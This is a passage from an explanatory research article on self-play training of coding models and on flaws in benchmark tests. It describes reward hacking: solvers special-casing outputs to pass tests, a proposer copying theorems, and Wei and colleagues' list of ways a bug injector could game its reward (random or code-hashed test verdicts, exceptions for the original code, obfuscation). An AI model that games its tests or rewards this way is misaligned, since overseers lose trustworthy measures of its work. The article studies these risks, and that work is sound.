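The seventh consistency check doesn't prevent this, because it works on whole files. If the injector had also removed a line in `tokens.py` that strips punctuation, restoring the file would still fix the test about capitals. The check would pass even if no test contained punctuation, and a repair that didn't restore the punctuation line would then pass the tests too.

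*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two measurements of this problem on the SWE-bench family. In one, reviewers read 251 repairs by a GPT-4 agent and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, which covered three systems, an average of 7.8% of the repairs that passed were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening existing tests. It writes tests for code the original tests miss, then writes plausible wrong repairs and adds tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of the rejected repairs may be correct, because the new tests can also be wrong. Before the main evaluation, the researchers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference repair, and they revised or removed those tests.

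### Valid repairs that fail

Suppose the library had a third test, which checks that `split_words("The cat")` returns `["the", "cat"]`. The repair inside `count_words` would fail this test. If users only ever call `count_words`, that repair is as good as the original, and it would fail because of a difference they would never notice.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. They found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests requiring particular implementation details, and another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A correct repair that uses another name fails before any test can run.

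With other faults included, 59.4% of the 138 tasks were flawed. OpenAI had selected tasks that its model often failed, so that figure overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. It explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. In 9.4% of all tasks, the most common problem the engineers reported was the opposite, that the tests accept incomplete repairs.

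Because of these flaws, some of the additional successes that *Self-play SWE-RL* reports after training could be incomplete repairs that passed weak tests. Strict tests alone can't explain the improvement, since the model was evaluated on the same tests before and after training.

In training, *Self-play SWE-RL* reduces unfair rejections by showing the solver the tests. A solver that can read the third test knows that `split_words` has to return lower-case words. But it could also make `count_words` return 4 whenever the text is "The cat saw the dog", and pass without otherwise fixing how the code handles capitals. Wei and colleagues didn't observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future versions. Hidden tests would catch the special case, but the solver would again have to guess what they require.

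Solvers can find other shortcuts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a codebase and the model must rebuild it. The model sometimes recovered deleted details from leftover files instead of working them out.

### Can a model describe the bug accurately?

People usually report bugs in prose, so training on prose descriptions is closer to ordinary use. SWE-smith and *SWE-at-Scale* have a model write an issue from the code changes, one failing test and the test output. This brings back the risk that the issue misdescribes the task.

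Showing the model only one test is a weakness, because a typical SWE-smith task has six failing tests and a typical combined bug has 15. The model also sees the changes and the output, but it may concentrate on that one test. Human-written issues can also describe only part of what the tests check. One task in SWE-bench Verified describes a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests cover three, and models often fix the described problem and fail on the other two.

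Yang and colleagues tested model-written issues by training on 600 tasks while varying the type of description. The trained model solved 7.7% of SWE-bench Verified with model-written issues, 7.8% with the original human-written issues, 7.3% with a failing test as the description, and 6.4% with a fixed text. All differences are within the margin of error.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how accurate the descriptions were, because Yang and colleagues trained only on successful repairs. If a description was so misleading that every attempt failed, the task dropped out of the training data.

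Wei and colleagues tried to have their model write issues during self-play but gave up. The generated issues repeated the test changes, contradicted themselves and became increasingly alike. They attribute these problems to the model's limited writing ability and a reward that did not encourage clear or varied descriptions.

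## What does a proposer learn to write when its reward depends on difficulty?

A proposer can lower the solver's solve rate by writing a harder task or an unclear one. *Absolute Zero* rewards both the same way because its reward depends only on how many of the solver's eight attempts succeed. Training could therefore teach a proposer to write misleading tasks, although in published experiments the difficulty reward has had only small effects on the solver's scores.

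### An ambiguous task can earn more than a sound one

Suppose the statement asks for the second-largest number in a list, and the reference program counts repeated numbers separately. If the tests include ties for the largest number and only 15% of the solver's attempts count repeats, the solve rate will be about 15%. The solver could easily write either program, so the low solve rate comes entirely from the ambiguous wording.

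If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is:

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The last term removes the reward when all eight attempts fail. The ambiguous task earns 0.85 − 0.27 = 0.58 on average, while a sound task that the solver completes half the time earns only 0.50. The highest possible average is 0.65, at a solve rate of 26%. (These calculations are original and don't come from any of the papers discussed here.)

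Two other rewards reverse the order. Like the first, they give 0 when all attempts succeed or all fail.

| Proposer's reward | Ambiguous task, solved 15% of the time | Sound task, solved 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − s | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1 for any mixed result | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Highest at s = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen and colleagues) uses the second reward for maths problems, and Chae and colleagues tested the third. The sound task gets a higher reward under both, but only because its solve rate is closer to one half. If the solver's attempts split evenly between two readings of an ambiguous task, that task gets the same reward as the sound one in every row, and no reward based only on the solve rate can separate them.

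The incentive to write the 15% task is weak, though. With only eight attempts per task, rewards vary so much that it would take about 100 tasks of each kind for the difference between 0.58 and 0.50 to reach two standard errors. But a full training run has 500 steps with 64 proposals of each type per step, so even a weak incentive could add up.

In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a proposer rewarded only for medium difficulty often writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. In their system, which covers tool use and logic puzzles, the proposer gets no reward unless the task passes a validity filter. The filter requires, among other conditions, that the solver's most common answer match the proposer's.

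This filter would reject the ambiguous task above, because most attempts give the other answer. It would also reject a sound task on which most attempts make the same mistake, and it would accept a task that the proposer and solver misread in the same way.

### How could a proposer exploit the reward?

Wei and colleagues analyse this question in an appendix to *Self-play SWE-RL*, where the proposer is the bug injector. The solver's reward is highest when it repairs every bug, but the injector's is highest when the solver succeeds at a certain rate, which they put at about 20% with eight attempts. But their reward is a rescaled version of the one in *Absolute Zero*, so it has the same optimum, which is 26% by the formula above.

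An injector that could hold the solve rate there, whatever the solver did, would earn the highest expected reward while the solver learned nothing useful. Wei and colleagues describe how it could get around successive restrictions:

- If the injector can change the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the most profitable probability.
- If the tests have to be deterministic, it can compute the verdict from the text of the submitted code. The same repair then always gets the same verdict, but different repairs get unpredictable ones.
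- If the original code has to pass, the test can include an exception for that exact code.
- If the injector can't change the tests, it can make the program itself fail at random and obfuscate the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the cause.

*Self-play SWE-RL* restores the original test files before grading. But the injector also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, so it might be able to put a random verdict in one of those instead.

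A similar trick would work in *Absolute Zero*. A program could scramble a number in so many steps that the solver can't follow them, then return the remainder after division by 4. It would run without errors, give the same output every time and use no forbidden modules. If the solver guessed among the four possible remainders, it would be right 25% of the time, and the proposer's reward would average 0.65, almost exactly the highest average possible.

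Another strategy uses only sound tasks. The proposer finds one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust, such as multiplying long numbers, and adds digits as the solver improves. It could also chain several problems together. If the solver gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves a chain of six 26% of the time. When the solver improves to 90% per step, a chain of 13 brings the solve rate back to about 25%. Wei and colleagues call this a "tunnel-vision" strategy, because the solver practises one narrow skill and eventually stops improving. They point out that this strategy applies to *Absolute Zero* too.

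They doubt that a practical proposer would find the best strategies. They argue that even a superintelligent model may be unable to design them if it isn't aware of its training setting. Reinforcement learning also has to start from something the proposer already writes occasionally. A codebase obfuscated around a random failure is unlikely to appear by chance, but vague wording appears often, so ambiguity seems the more likely problem in practice.

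Wei and colleagues propose three precautions. Developers should base the tasks on a large and varied collection of real code or documents. They should also keep the proposer close to its initial instructions, so that it learns to pass the consistency checks and roughly adjust difficulty without learning the tunnel-vision strategy. They shouldn't use self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued grounding in human language.

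The last precaution matters for induction tasks, where the proposer writes a message to the solver. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had to communicate in a game developed languages that were effective but unlike human ones. In *Absolute Zero*, one model plays both roles, so its messages could in principle come to help the solver without accurately describing the program in ordinary English.

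### What did the proposer write in *Absolute Zero*?

Zhao and colleagues found that the proposed programs became more complex and more varied during training, although the reward measured neither. Some of the complexity was unnecessary. The proposer's programs scored 0.27 points higher on average than the ones the solver wrote for the same induction tasks, on a measure that adds at least one point for each branch or loop. The researchers conclude that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted, but the difference is about one extra branch or loop in every four programs.

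The program that tests whether a string begins with "code" has some of this padding. After comparing the start of the string, it checks whether the input is shorter than "code" but returns False either way. The matrix program described earlier ends with a step that is labelled as a transformation but leaves every value unchanged. Deduction and abduction tasks built on such programs are still sound because the solver can see the code, but part of the difficulty comes from working out which lines matter.

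At step 132, the Llama-3.1-8B model wrote in its reasoning that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues present this as a safety concern, but it is weak evidence of the reward's effect because the proposer was already prompted to write a difficult IQ test.

The proposer and solver have been described as mildly adversarial, since one's reward often falls when the other's rises. The proposer earns nothing for unsolvable tasks, which limits the conflict.

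In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by having about half of the new programs build on one to three earlier ones. A filter rejected programs that didn't use all the earlier ones they had been given. The model often satisfied the filter by calling an earlier program and returning its result unchanged. The experiment produced no significant improvement. The researchers suggest running the new program and the earlier one and penalising the proposer when the outputs match, but they didn't try this. A program that only added 1 to the earlier program's result would still pass this check.

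Global variables exposed answers especially often in tasks where the solver had to find an input. For example, a program might define a list called `target` and return whether the input equals it, so the solver only has to copy the list.

Zhao and colleagues offer two reasons why removing these variables hurt performance. They suggest that the proposer couldn't learn properly because its reward depended on an edited program instead of the one it wrote. They also believe a solver still does useful reasoning when it can see the answer, and compare this to rationalization, a training technique in which a model sees the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.

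A proposer rewarded for difficulty can still benefit from putting helpful hints in its comments, because a task that is too hard also earns little reward. If the solver succeeds 2% of the time, the expected reward is 0.13, and a hint that raises the success rate to 25% increases it to 0.65. The proposer can therefore increase its reward by making easy tasks more obscure and very hard tasks more transparent. Zhao and colleagues don't show that the proposer learned to give hints for this reason, and models often write comments without any such incentive.

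### What if the system doesn't check the programs?

The execution checks seem to matter far more than the form of the reward. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues trained a model to propose Python programs and predict their outputs, with and without a check that each program runs and gives the same output twice. They also varied the rewards. In some runs, the solver was rewarded for matching the interpreter's output, and in others for agreeing with its other attempts.

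| | Accuracy on output prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | about 14% |
| With the check, three combinations of rewards | 67% to 71% |
| Without the check, four combinations | 0.2% to 0.7% |

In the unchecked runs that graded answers against the interpreter, the training data filled with programs whose outputs depended on the hash seed, how Python displays decimals, or side effects. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to these programs. When they replaced Python with a tiny language that always returns a definite integer, the corresponding runs stayed near their starting accuracy.

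Every run trained the proposer, so the experiment doesn't show whether it learned to write such programs or wrote them from the start. The reward also differed from the one in *Absolute Zero*. Pu and colleagues define it as 1 − s even when s is 0, so an unpredictable program that is never solved earns the maximum reward. Even so, this reward didn't cause a collapse with the check in place.

It was hard to tell from benchmark scores when a small share of failing programs got past the check. In runs that rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself, Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of the programs that failed the check. The gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but validation accuracy held up until they admitted many more of the failing programs.

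All of these tasks asked for a program's output, so the experiment didn't test the effect of false messages in induction tasks.

### How much does the proposer's reward matter?

Replacing the difficulty reward barely changed the results in *Self-play SWE-RL*, which suggests that the reward did not strongly shape what the proposer wrote. One reason Wei and colleagues give is that estimating the solve rate from a few attempts smooths out the reward. By the formula above, any solve rate from 16% to 39% earns at least 90% of the maximum, so the injector gets little guidance within that range.

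This result is only partly reassuring. Bug injection leaves less room for misstatement because the tests come from existing software. The runs also lasted only 150 steps, and a weak incentive could have more effect in a longer run.

Training the proposer also added only 1.4 points in *Absolute Zero*. Zhao and colleagues suspect the gain was small because learning two roles at once interferes with both. The proposer still changed when only the solver was rewarded, because the two roles share weights. The comparison therefore shows that a separate proposer reward adds little, but not that the solver would do as well with a fixed collection of tasks.

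Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer is the critical component because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult tasks, but their experiments give limited support for rewarding it by difficulty. The reward that aims for a 50% solve rate slightly lowered accuracy and hardly changed how random the model's output was. When they stopped training the proposer in a 3B model, the output stayed more varied, but they report no accuracy for that run. They studied only *Absolute Zero*, with 3B and 7B models.

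Proposals got harder during training, as expected with a difficulty reward. Chae and colleagues measured this increase only on deduction tasks, so misleading messages can't explain it, but unnecessary complexity could partly explain it.

*CompassPlay* gives the clearest comparison of proposer rewards, using the same 7B coder model throughout:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
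| None, only the solver trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in *Absolute Zero* | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Similarity to training on maths problems | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The first row is a single run, and each of the others is an average of three runs. The third reward is the cosine similarity between the change a task would make to the model and the change the 32 outside maths problems would make.

The coding gain over the difficulty reward is large relative to the variation between runs. The maths gain could be chance, because the standard deviation for the new reward was 2.9. A full run with the new reward also takes 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. After 69 GPU-hours with each reward, the new reward led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths.

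The similarity reward doesn't check the message either. For an induction task, it treats the proposer's own program as the correct solution, even if the message describes something else. A false message might lower the similarity, but *CompassPlay* doesn't test this.

A more direct approach would be to train the solver on the proposed tasks and reward the proposer if the solver then does better on trusted problems. *CompassPlay* tested its own version of SOAR, a method that does this for groups of tasks. The single run took 109 GPU-hours and ended at 42.2% on coding, down from 46.6% at the start. All 64 tasks in a group shared one reward, so a misleading task received the same reward as the sound tasks in its group.

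### A proposer that learned to copy

*CompassPlay*'s experiments with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, provide the strongest evidence that a proposer can learn to exploit its reward. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new theorem. It earned more if training on the new theorem's proof would change the solver in the same direction as training on the original proof. Copying the original theorem is an easy way to achieve this.

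By iteration 75, 96% of the proposals eligible for the reward were close copies. In an audit at iteration 39, 77.5% were the same theorem with only names or spacing changed. With a difficulty reward, close copies fell below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying the similarity reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the original reduced renamed copies to 1.0% in a comparable audit.

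Lean accepted every copy because each was a valid theorem with a valid proof. The proposer learned this shortcut quickly, probably because its prompt contained the text it needed to copy. Vague wording is also easy to produce, but the difficulty reward gives a much weaker incentive for it. Researchers could test whether that incentive matters by comparing the share of false or ambiguous messages at the start and end of training, but none of these coding experiments reports that comparison.
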